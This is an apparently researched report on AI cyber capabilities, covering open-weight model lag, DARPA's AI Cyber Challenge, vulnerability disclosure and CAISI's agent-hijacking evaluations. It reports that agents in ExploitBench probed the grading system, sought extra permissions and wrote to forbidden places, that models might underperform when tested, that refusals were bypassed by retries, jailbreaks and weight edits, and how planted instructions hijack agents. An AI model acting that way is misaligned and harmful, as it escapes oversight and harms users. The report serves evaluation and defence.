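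In the original ExploitBench study, a later check of 615 runs found 21 serious cases in which agents had probed the grading system, sought extra permissions or tried to write files in places they were not allowed to. The benchmark's controls blocked all of them. Blocked attempts do not make a score wrong, but they show why evaluators cannot assume that an agent will stay within the task.

Refusals, by contrast, can lower scores. CAISI switched off the American models' external filters but left their trained refusals in place, so even their scores may be slightly too low. GLM-5.2 never refused in ten ExploitBench tasks, but it refused most of 30 separate, openly malicious requests. It apparently responded more to a request's wording than to the skill involved. A safeguard test that used only openly malicious requests would have made the model look much safer than it was. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally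 refused AISI's tasks, mainly those involving reverse engineering, but AISI got past these refusals by trying again a few times.

The testers' choices can also lower some models' scores. CAISI ran ExploitBench with automatic prompts that encourage a model to continue or to submit its work. With similar prompts in the original study, GPT-5.5 gained some control inside V8 on 22 flaws instead of 13, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on 8 instead of 16, partly because of technical failures. A model that recognised it was being tested could also deliberately underperform, making it look less dangerous than it is.

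Leaked answers would have made Kimi K3's 32 per cent result too high, while a short test on the developer's servers could have made it too low. Leaks are unlikely to explain the result of 0 out of 41, because they could only have raised it. It is still unclear whether someone with the weights, more time and a better scaffold could get the model further.

### How far open-weight models trail

The lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare. AISI measures it by finding the earlier closed model that performs about as well as a new open one, then counting the months between their releases. Open models trailed by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In July 2026, AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months.

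Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index by the research organisation Epoch AI that combines several cyber benchmarks. The estimates differ partly because they cover different models and skills.

| Source | Open model | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields together | About 8 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Narrow cyber tasks | 5 months |
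| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Narrow cyber tasks | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber benchmarks | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6–7 months |

AISI and CAISI independently found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on short cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February, which makes the four-month estimate more convincing. GLM-5.2 was further behind on The Last Ones, one of AISI's cyber ranges. AISI considers its ranges weaker evidence of the gap between open-weight and closed models because it has so few of them, but the larger gap on The Last Ones would make sense if open-weight developers have found it harder to match closed models on long attacks than on isolated skills.

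Kimi K3 fits the same pattern. It averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, close to Opus 4.6's 16, and came out about five months after that model. It also finished the range a little over three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to finish it. The second comparison understates how far Kimi K3 lagged, because Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished three times as many runs.

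A lag calculated from past releases can't predict when open models will match a sudden jump in capability. AISI made this point in July about Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had improved much faster than earlier models. GLM-5.3 provided an early test in August. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) says that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's ExploitBench runs, GLM-5.3 produced full exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Chance could easily explain a difference that small. On this benchmark, an open model had caught up with Mythos Preview within about five months.

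Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it has a commercial interest in drawing attention to the dangers of open ones. Government tests support at least part of its account. On 17 September CAISI described GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found on 30 October that the model was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Neither finding shows that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview across all kinds of hacking, and Barry's longer lag suggests it does not.

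Fasano and colleagues also used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts. When they altered the weights to weaken the model's refusals, it could still do most of its normal work. An attacker who waits a few months for an open model can therefore use it without effective supervision.

That attacker may also pay much less. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI spent an average of $12.50 per task with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, based on advertised prices. A model with an older level of skill, at about a fortieth of the cost, could be more useful than the best available model for attacking thousands of poorly secured organisations.

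Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* argues that a ban on open models would be impossible to enforce, and that governments should prepare for powerful models without safeguards. A week after Kimi K3's release, it judged that Chinese open models could not yet do much damage. That judgement was soon out of date, because GLM-5.3 appeared the next month and by November British officials were linking cheap open models to real attacks. The argument about enforcement still applies, mainly to models already published, because copies can cross borders whatever any one government decides. Before publication, a developer can still delay the weights or reduce a dangerous skill, as Z.ai and Moonshot later did.

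AISI recommends combining measures in training, safeguards, auditing and access, but says that none of them guarantees safety. Most organisations have less time to prepare than the lag between closed and open models suggests. Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so other defenders could not use it while open models were catching up.

If the gap of four to seven months held for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, an open-weight equivalent would appear between January and April 2027. Peter Haigh of the NCSC expects attackers to run such models on their own computers during 2027, which would fit that timing.

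## The AI Cyber Challenge, and what to do with an unknown flaw

UK AISI and CAISI mostly test how well AI systems attack. Between 2023 and 2025, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran a public contest called the AI Cyber Challenge to test whether AI systems could find and repair software flaws. The systems in the final also found flaws in real software that the organisers had not planted, so someone had to decide whom to tell and when.

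### How the contest worked

Forty-two teams entered, and seven reached the final in August 2025. Each team built a cyber reasoning system, a program that looks for flaws and writes repairs without human help. DARPA had held a similar contest from 2014 to 2016, but it used simplified programs on a contrived computer architecture, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the paper by the AI Cyber Challenge's winning team. The new contest used real open-source software, and DARPA favoured programs that hospitals and other critical services depend on.

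*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), written partly by organisers and contestants, gives the most detailed account of the competition. In the final, the systems ran by themselves for about 143 hours. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. Of the 48 scored tasks, 16 required a system to search a whole program for flaws, and 32 required it to examine a set of changes, as a developer might before accepting new code.

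A system earned up to two points for proving that a flaw existed with an input that made the program crash or misbehave. A working patch earned up to six points, and judging whether a security alert was genuine earned up to one. Linking the proof, patch and alert for the same flaw earned up to seven, though a wrong link could lose the system as many. Points also fell with time.

Wrong reports waste developers' time, so DARPA cut a team's points on any task where many of its submissions were wrong. The cuts that Zhang and colleagues report fit a formula in which a team kept 1 − (1 − r)⁴ of its points, where r is the share of its submissions that were correct. A team with 90 per cent of its submissions correct lost almost nothing, while one with 40 per cent correct lost 13 per cent of its points. Without this penalty, the security company Theori would have finished second instead of third.

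### Planted flaws as test material

Organisers who plant flaws know how many there are, so they can calculate what share a system found. Nobody knows the total for ordinary software, so a system that finds 18 flaws may have found most of them or hardly any. Planting flaws also lets organisers count mistakes. The contestants received 13 security alerts, for example, and the organisers knew that five were false.

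Most of the planted flaws were new, though the organisers modelled them on old ones. This kept the answers out of the language models' training data, but not the original code, which came from well-known public projects. The models could therefore in principle have spotted the changes from memory, as GLM-5.3 did in Irregular's test.

The choice of flaws affects the score too. A few were backdoors labelled with the word "flag", and a system could repair these by deleting them. Zhang and colleagues measured the difficulty of the set by running fuzzing, an older testing method, without any AI, and found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The organisers had deliberately made some of those easy to find because they wanted to test repair rather than discovery.

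Finding real flaws is better evidence that a system is useful, but the results are slower and more expensive to score because people have to decide whether each reported flaw is genuine, new and serious.

### Joining a language model to older tools

Fuzzing means running a program on a very large number of slightly altered inputs and watching for crashes. The fuzzer keeps any input that reaches a new part of the program and alters it further. Fuzzing requires no understanding of the code and works well when a slightly damaged input is enough to expose a flaw. It works badly when the program accepts only inputs in a strict format, because random changes usually break the format.

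A language model can read the code, work out the input format and write a short script that produces valid inputs. It can also pick out suspicious code and try to build an input that triggers a flaw there. Five of the seven systems passed these attempts to the fuzzer, including failed ones, because an input that almost triggers a flaw is a good starting point for further changes. Three systems also gave the model data on which parts of the program the fuzzer had reached.

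Fuzzing alone found 30 of the 40 planted flaws in C programs, but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs, whose inputs often have to follow more complicated rules. Six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing missed. Of the 22 flaws that only the systems found, 15 were in tasks that supplied a set of recent changes, so the models did best when the task indicated roughly where to look.

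The teams relied on language models to different degrees. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* reports that Theori's leader told reporters its system would still work without its non-AI parts. Another team, 42-b3yond-6ug, relied on fuzzing and used language models mainly to write the starting inputs. In *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the contest's manager, Carney, said the teams spent $359,000 in total, $82,000 of it on language models.

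### Checking the patches

A patched program had to build, no longer crash on the original input, and still pass the project's own tests. Most systems ran all these checks before submitting anything. In the final, the organisers also tested each patch against the proofs from all seven teams. This extra test catches patches that block one harmful input but not others.

Many bad patches pass automatic checks. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws, with proofs, to Anthropic's Claude Code and to a simpler patching agent. Claude Code's patches for 53 flaws passed every automatic check, but experts who read them rejected 20. For the simpler agent, they rejected 26 of 57. Some patches stopped the crash without removing its cause, for instance by limiting how many times a faulty loop could repeat. One patch made an image program produce the wrong colours.

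The best contest systems were more accurate, but about 16 per cent of Team Atlanta's patches and 21 per cent of those from Trail of Bits were still wrong. A patch that only hides a flaw can be worse than none, because the maintainers will think they have fixed it.

### The results of the final

DARPA first announced that the final contained 70 planted flaws, and press reports used that figure. DARPA later corrected it to 63 in *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The semifinal counts match those DARPA (2024) published at the time.

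| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, as announced | Final, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 70 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (77%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (61%) | 43 (68%) |

The teams patched 68 per cent of all the planted flaws and 80 per cent of those they found. The corrected page wrongly describes the 68 per cent as a share of the flaws they found.

The rise from 37 to 86 per cent reflects both better systems and a different test. The two rounds used different flaws and mostly different software, and the semifinal gave credit for a patch only if the same system had proved the flaw existed. Both figures also combine the flaws found by all the teams, so they overstate what any one system could do.

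The ranking is weak evidence about the underlying technology. Team Atlanta won with 393 points and Trail of Bits came second with 219, but Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gaps between teams to reliability. One large program needed about a terabyte of disk space once built, and it probably caused two of the leading systems to fail. A system that reliably ran only fuzzing and a basic patching agent could have finished in the top three.

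DARPA reported a cost of $152 per task. Carney's slides define a task as any one success, whether a proof, a patch, a judged alert or a set of links, so the figure is not the price of a repair, although Infosecurity Magazine printed it as "$152 Per Fix". Total spending of $359,000 divided by $152 gives about 2,360 successes, so the count must include many results for the same flaws. Dividing the same spending by the 43 planted flaws that the teams patched gives about $8,300 per flaw, which overstates the cost of a repair because several teams often repaired the same flaw. Neither figure includes two years of engineers' time.

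The count of real flaws has grown since the final. DARPA reported 18, six in C programs and 12 in Java, and 11 patches, all for Java programs. Zhang and colleagues count 25 real flaws and 12 patches. Woeste's *Hack to the Future* reports 27 flaws and says that Ada Logics, a security company, reproduced every one.

Reproducing a bug does not prove that it is a security problem. Some of the 27 bugs fell outside what the affected project tries to protect against. The maintainers of one document-processing library, for example, warn users to expect errors of any type, so an input that causes an error is not a vulnerability. Maintainers had already fixed other bugs before the reports arrived, and Google's public fuzzing service had already found one.

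### What AI has found in real software since

After the final, DARPA offered the finalists further prizes for securing real projects. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database engine SQLite, according to Cybersecurity Dive. They first had to modify their systems, which had looked for planted flaws and written reports for a scoring program rather than for people. Woeste gives separate figures for one finalist, which found 62 flaws in 26 projects. Maintainers confirmed 43 of those flaws and patched 36.

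General-purpose models were also improving. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* dates the first discovery of a previously unknown flaw by an AI model to 2024 and reports that such finds came in ones and tens through most of 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 then found more than 500 such flaws in early 2026. In April, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, in which selected partners use Mythos Preview to search their own software. Anthropic itself searches open-source projects and publishes a running count. These are the totals Anthropic (2026) gave for 2 November, covering all its models.

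| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms judged 94 per cent of the findings they reviewed to be valid, but the rate for the whole list may be lower because Anthropic sends them the findings that look most serious first. Anthropic also counts a finding as valid if somebody had already reported it or if the maintainers are unlikely to fix it. 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without outside review.

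Anthropic engaged the reviewing firms, so their verdicts are not fully independent. A maintainer's decision to write a patch is better evidence, and Anthropic calls patches a more reliable measure, though a slow one. Maintainers have confirmed at least 629 flaws by writing patches, far more than the contest produced but a small fraction of those reported by Anthropic's models.

In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) checked Anthropic's public ledger about five months into the project. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities. The ledger showed 202 fixed findings and 245 withdrawn ones, while Anthropic claimed 421 patches on its dashboard. Among findings whose severity both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3 per cent. One of five reports to the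 maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, turned out to describe a vulnerability.

Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser after testing Mythos Preview, but Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* notes that only three warranted an entry in CVE, the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The security specialist Bruce Schneier disputes that the model is unusual. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* reports that the company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller public models. Reproducing a find is weaker evidence than making one, because anyone repeating it already knows there is something to look for. CAISI's ExploitBench results do not settle the dispute either, because that benchmark uses known flaws.

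### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

Both DARPA and Anthropic handled their finds through coordinated disclosure, the usual practice among security researchers. It has these steps:

1. The finder reproduces the flaw and checks that it is real, still present and within what the project tries to protect against.
2. The finder tells the maintainers privately, with a proof and, ideally, a suggested patch.
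3. The maintainers judge how serious the flaw is, then write and test a fix. Both sides keep the details secret in the meantime.
4. The maintainers release the fix, often with a public advisory.
5. The finder publishes the details.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that, by convention, the details of a flaw become public 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a fix if the fix comes sooner. The deadline gives maintainers a reason to read the report, and the delay after a fix gives users time to install it before the details are public.

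Ada Logics, the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF) and Kudu Dynamics, which ran the contest for DARPA, contacted the maintainers about the flaws found in the contest. For each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, it also publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the details that does not reveal them. When it later publishes the details, anyone can recalculate the code and check that Anthropic has not altered them. The hash does not show whether the flaw is real. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) objected in June that outsiders still had to take the company's word for most of its claims.

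### Whether a government should keep a flaw secret

A government that learns of a zero-day can also keep it secret and use it to break into adversaries' systems. The US decides whether to disclose or keep a flaw through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The process's public charter, the White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), makes disclosure the default "absent a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw. An agency submits a newly discovered flaw to a secretariat, and representatives of several agencies decide what to do with it. According to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes*, the secretariat is the National Security Agency, whose own work includes foreign electronic spying.

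Britain published its Equities Process a year later. A panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies and the NCSC considers each flaw first. An Equity Board, usually chaired by someone from the NCSC, considers it next and includes other departments where necessary. An oversight committee under the NCSC's chief executive handles disputed cases, according to Tech Monitor. ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community* reports that officials review every decision within twelve months. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, an independent watchdog, oversees the process.

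Officials who defend keeping some flaws secret point to what they learn by using them. *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (National Cryptologic Foundation, 2017) quotes Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator in 2017, on "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked". The British commissioner's office gives terrorism and the sexual exploitation of children as examples. The NCSC has also had to explain why a defensive agency takes part. *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret* (Infosecurity Magazine) gives one answer, that the intelligence agencies would look for flaws anyway, and without the NCSC nobody would argue for the defenders.

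Critics reply that a secret flaw leaves every user of the software exposed, including the government's own citizens. Governments also lose secrets, and the Washington Times (2017) linked the publication of the American charter to concern about classified hacking tools that had escaped government control and were then used in large attacks. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process* objects that Britain's decision-makers come almost entirely from the intelligence community. Lawfare observes that there is little data on how the US process works, so outsiders can't easily judge how well it balances these interests.

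Much of the disagreement depends on how likely somebody else is to find the same flaw. If a rival has a 1 per cent chance of finding it each month, the chance over the twelve months before a British review is about 11 per cent. At 5 per cent a month, it is 46 per cent. AI systems that search the same public code probably raise these chances. Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and the same happened to some of the contest's finds. Frequent rediscovery weakens the case for keeping a flaw secret, because the secret is more dangerous while it lasts and is useful for less time. AI could also make a lost flaw easy to replace, so an agency would give up less by disclosing it.

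### Flaws that an evaluator finds

Evaluators may face the same choice. AISI's Zero Energy range runs ordinary Windows software, so a zero-day that a model found there would affect everyone else who uses that software. Both equities documents were written before either country had an AI testing institute.

The American charter applies to departments and agencies generally, whenever the government "obtains knowledge" of a new flaw that is not public. CAISI is part of a federal agency, so a zero-day found in one of its tests seems to be covered. The contest's real flaws, which DARPA learned of through its own event and sent to maintainers, seem to be covered too. It is less clear when a government "obtains knowledge" of something that a model wrote. A single run on Zero Energy used tens of millions of tokens, and a flaw could be described in a transcript that nobody has read.

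The British definition is narrower. IPCO's *The Equities Process* defines an "equity" as a vulnerability known to GCHQ. UK AISI is not part of GCHQ, so a flaw it discovers is not an equity under this definition until it tells the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ. Whether the flaw enters the process could therefore depend on whom UK AISI tells first.

A public commitment to disclose would remove this uncertainty. It would also help evaluators get access, because a developer or software maker may hesitate to cooperate with testers who might pass its flaws to spies. The case against a blanket promise is the NCSC's own argument that a small number of flaws may be worth more to national security if kept secret. Neither process covers a private company that uses its own model to find flaws. Anthropic follows its own policy, and CEPA's *What’s the Best Way to Defend Against AI Hacking?* asks who should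 decide whether to disclose a flaw when a company controls the model.

### When reports arrive faster than repairs

Committees that consider flaws one at a time could not handle thousands of them. A government that disclosed them all would pass the problem on to maintainers, who are already short of time. CNCF's *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026) describes a sharp rise in poor AI-generated reports, each of which may take hours or days to assess. Good reports also take time, and several maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down.

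Maintainers are patching flaws far more slowly than Anthropic is reporting them. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had patched 97 of them, according to Openwall's (2026) copy of the dashboard. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 and they had patched 629. Between those dates, maintainers received six to seven new reports for every flaw they patched, and the number of unpatched flaws tripled to about 4,500. At that rate of patching, clearing the backlog would take almost four years, even if no more reports arrived.

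Some of those reports need no patch because they are wrong, duplicated or trivial, and Anthropic misses some fixes that maintainers release without an advisory. Even so, the 90-day convention is proving hard to apply. Every flaw reported by 22 May had passed 90 days by late August. Even if all 629 patches were for those early reports, 967 of the reports would still have had no known patch in November. When the deadline passes without a patch, the finder can publish the details, which helps attackers, or wait, which removes the pressure that the deadline was meant to create.

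Delays in reporting flaws also matter. About 33,000 of Anthropic's findings had not reached any maintainer by November. Many may be false alarms, but any real flaw among them leaves the software's users as exposed as if an intelligence agency had deliberately kept it secret. Because the list is so long, it would also be valuable to anyone who stole it.

AI can write both reports and patches, but some of the patches in DARPA's contest were wrong, so someone still has to review them. Repairs go much faster when the code's owners make them. Businesses used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own software in three weeks, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and go through every step of disclosure. Sorting reports by severity would help volunteers only if the ratings were right, and maintainers disagreed with many of Claude's ratings.

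To reduce maintainers' work, OSTIF and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which handled the contest's flaws, plan to check reports and proposed patches before maintainers receive them, as Ada Logics did with the 27 from the final. Woeste suggests that AI systems should also read a project's security policy before reporting, which would have eliminated some of those 27. OpenSSF's *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026) collects similar advice from maintainers. These measures reduce the number of useless reports, but a person must still review the fix for each real flaw, and users must install it. In health care, patching a vulnerability takes 491 days on average, according to an ARPA-H official quoted in Infosecurity Magazine.

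## DeepSeek and ChatGPT agent, and security flaws in AI products

AI products have security flaws, both in the models and in the software around them. In 2025 CAISI tested how easily attackers could take control of agents built on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and compared them with agents built on American models. CAISI and UK AISI also worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to find flaws in the companies' products and safeguards. OpenAI fixed the two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT agent within one business day, far faster than volunteers have been repairing open-source software.

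### The layers of an AI product

A model needs a lot of other software before anyone can use it. Together, the model and this software form roughly five layers.

| Layer | What it does | What a flaw could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Model files | Store the model's parameters | The computer that opens the file, or anyone who relies on a sabotaged model |
| Machine-learning libraries | Load models and carry out their calculations | Every product built on the library |
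| Model servers | Receive users' requests and return the answers | Users' conversations, access keys and the model itself |
| Model hubs and package registries | Distribute models and code | Publishers' accounts, and everyone who downloads a tampered file |
| Agent tools | Let a model read email, browse websites or run commands | Any account, file or machine the agent can reach |

Model files can be dangerous in two ways. Some formats let a file contain code that runs when a program opens it. Safer formats store only data, but somebody may still have sabotaged the model during training. America First Policy Institute's *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* calls such sabotage model poisoning and distinguishes it from agent hijacking, which happens while an agent is in use. A scan for malicious code would not detect poisoning, because the sabotage is in the model's parameters.

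Researchers have found flaws in several layers of real products. In January 2025, the security company Wiz discovered an exposure at DeepSeek and published its findings after DeepSeek had fixed it (Axios, *DeepSeek's models are easier to manipulate than U.S. counterparts, research finds*, 2025). In July 2026, models in an OpenAI test used stolen login details and zero-days to get into the servers of Hugging Face, a model hub.

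Agent tools are an attractive target because users connect them to their own accounts. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Fixed ChatGPT Security Flaw That Put Gmail Data at Risk* (2025) describes a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which searches the web and a user's linked accounts to answer complex questions. Researchers at the security company Radware found that attackers could have used it to extract data from a linked Gmail account. In June 2026, the company Zenity disclosed another flaw in ChatGPT's agents, and OpenAI fixed it four days later, according to SecurityWeek.

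### How an agent-hijacking test works

Agents are vulnerable to hijacking because a model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as a single input. An email or web page can contain text that looks like an instruction, and the model cannot reliably distinguish it from the user's instructions. Hijacking differs from jailbreaking, in which the user tries to get past a model's safeguards, because the user of a hijacked agent is usually the victim.

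CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from January 2025, explains how to test for this. CAISI used AgentDojo, an open-source framework from the Swiss university ETH Zurich, which simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging program Slack. Each test scenario works as follows:

1. The tester gives the agent a legitimate task, such as summarising the day's email.
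2. The tester plants an instruction to do something harmful in the material that the agent will read.
3. The agent works on the legitimate task with simulated tools, so nothing it does affects a real account.
4. The tester checks whether the agent carried out the planted instruction.

The attack success rate is the share of scenarios in which the agent carried out the planted instruction. An agent could get a rate of zero by refusing to read anything, so the framework also measures usefulness, according to Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*.

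The score depends heavily on how hard the testers try. CAISI tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been one of the models most resistant to AgentDojo's standard attacks. The strongest of those attacks succeeded 11 per cent of the time. Testers from CAISI and UK AISI then developed attacks specifically for this model on one set of workspace tasks and measured them on another. The best of these succeeded 81 per cent of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the product.

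An average success rate can also hide the most serious risks. CAISI looked separately at five planted tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. The success rate averaged 57 per cent but varied widely between tasks. An attack that rarely succeeds may still matter more than a frequent one if it does far more damage. CAISI was particularly concerned about the task of running a malicious program, because the agent often complied and the attacker could then launch other attacks from the user's computer.

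When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 per cent. If every attempt had an independent 57 per cent chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly succeed. The smaller rise suggests that some attacks failed consistently and others worked only some of the time. Testing each attack once therefore understates the risk when an attacker can keep sending emails.

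### What CAISI found about DeepSeek

CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). CAISI used 19 benchmarks across all subjects, including private ones it built with universities and other federal agencies.

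Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than those based on the U.S. frontier models evaluated. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, so the gap for the other two was presumably larger. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent deceptive emails, ran malicious software and gave away users' login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the U.S. models.

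NIST's announcement does not give the number of hijacking scenarios, the two success rates behind the ratio of 12, or which of the four American models count as frontier models. The ratio could mean 12 per cent against 1 or 60 per cent against 5, which are very different risks for users. News coverage of the full report provides some of the missing rates. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37 per cent of tests and American models in 4 per cent. According to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, V3.1 produced deceptive emails in 48 per cent of hijacking attempts in one set of tests, while the leading American model produced none.

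A ratio based on single attempts also exaggerates the difference between agents when an attacker can try repeatedly. Suppose 4 per cent of attempts succeed against one agent and 48 per cent against another, a twelvefold difference. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 25 of them has about a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once against the first agent and is almost certain to succeed against the second.

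The finding matters partly because so many people use these models. NIST reports that downloads of DeepSeek's models from sharing platforms had grown by nearly 1,000 per cent since January 2025. That January, the security company Enkrypt AI had also called DeepSeek "highly susceptible" to planted instructions, according to Axios.

### Whether the comparison was fair

The evaluation had an openly political purpose. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI called the results preliminary and said that including a model was not an endorsement, according to MeriTalk.

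Hartford calls the evaluation a "political hit piece" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He makes AI models without the usual restrictions, so he has an interest in defending open models, but several of his objections deserve an answer.

He objects that CAISI left out other open-weight models, such as Llama and Mistral, which might have been just as easy to manipulate. CAISI did include one American open-weight model, gpt-oss, but one is too few to show whether the weakness came from DeepSeek's training or was common among open-weight models. NIST's announcement also gives no separate hijacking result for gpt-oss.

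Hartford also points out that CAISI did not test older American models for jailbreaking. CAISI's earlier work on hijacking supports his point, since its tailored attacks succeeded 81 per cent of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an American model released less than a year before the DeepSeek evaluation. The two tests used different attacks, so the rates are not directly comparable, but attackers could clearly hijack agents from other developers too.

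DeepSeek's gap in hacking skill also depends on which American model it is compared with. NIST compares the best American model with the best DeepSeek model and finds the gap largest in software engineering and cyber tasks. CAISI later published Cybench scores of 73.5 per cent for GPT-5, 49.5 for gpt-oss, 46.9 for Opus 4 and 40 for DeepSeek V3.1. GPT-5 led V3.1 by 33.5 points, but the other two American models led it by only about seven to ten.

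Hartford also complains that outsiders cannot reproduce tests on private benchmarks. This is a real drawback, but if CAISI published the tasks, developers could train on them, and a model might then resist the published attacks without being any safer against new ones. CAISI could publish example scenarios and full results while keeping the scored tasks private, and it has released its improvements to AgentDojo.

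His strongest point is that the evaluation found no backdoor or spyware in DeepSeek's models. People who use DeepSeek's app send their data to China, but those who run the weights on their own computers do not. A local copy can still be easy to hijack, even if nobody created the weakness deliberately. If its owner connects it to email, an outsider may be able to make it forward private files by sending a malicious message.

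CAISI may also have compared different kinds of system. Ticong reports that CAISI ran all the models from local weights, but it cannot have done so for GPT-5 and Opus 4, whose weights are not public. In a 2026 evaluation, CAISI ran Chinese open-weight models on its own servers and reached American models through online services with their public safeguards on. This fairly compares what customers get, but it does not show how much of the difference comes from the models themselves.

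### Hijacking tests since DeepSeek

Another Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, did better in that 2026 evaluation. CAISI used HijackEval, a private benchmark with four malicious tasks, and planted the instructions in emails, calendar entries or documents. For each model, it tried 31 public attacks on one set of scenarios, then measured the most effective one on another set. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

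CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of this search than other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones. This test used one malicious task and one place to plant instructions, with five repeats, so CAISI concluded only that GLM-5.2 was "probably" more robust than other open-weight models. The result is still evidence that not every Chinese or open-weight model shares DeepSeek's weakness.

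CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public competition in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 frontier models. They found at least one successful attack against every model. Attacks succeeded far more often against some models than others, and more capable models were not consistently safer.

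Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but not the other way round. An attacker can therefore develop an attack against a robust model and reuse it on weaker ones. This also means that a model's resistance to attacks developed against weaker models is poor evidence of safety.

Since no model in the competition resisted every attack, developers also need to limit what a hijacked agent can do. In a Federal Register notice (2026) requesting advice on securing agents, NIST mentions the principle of least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions it needs for its task. For example, an agent that can read a calendar but cannot send email is much less useful to a thief.

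### Two flaws in ChatGPT agent

CAISI examined ChatGPT agent, a whole product rather than a model. OpenAI released the agent in July 2025 to carry out tasks on a computer for its users. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI received early access, which helped its team learn how the system worked, and then tested the released version.

CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT agent. In certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to remotely control the computer systems that the agent could reach during a session and to impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

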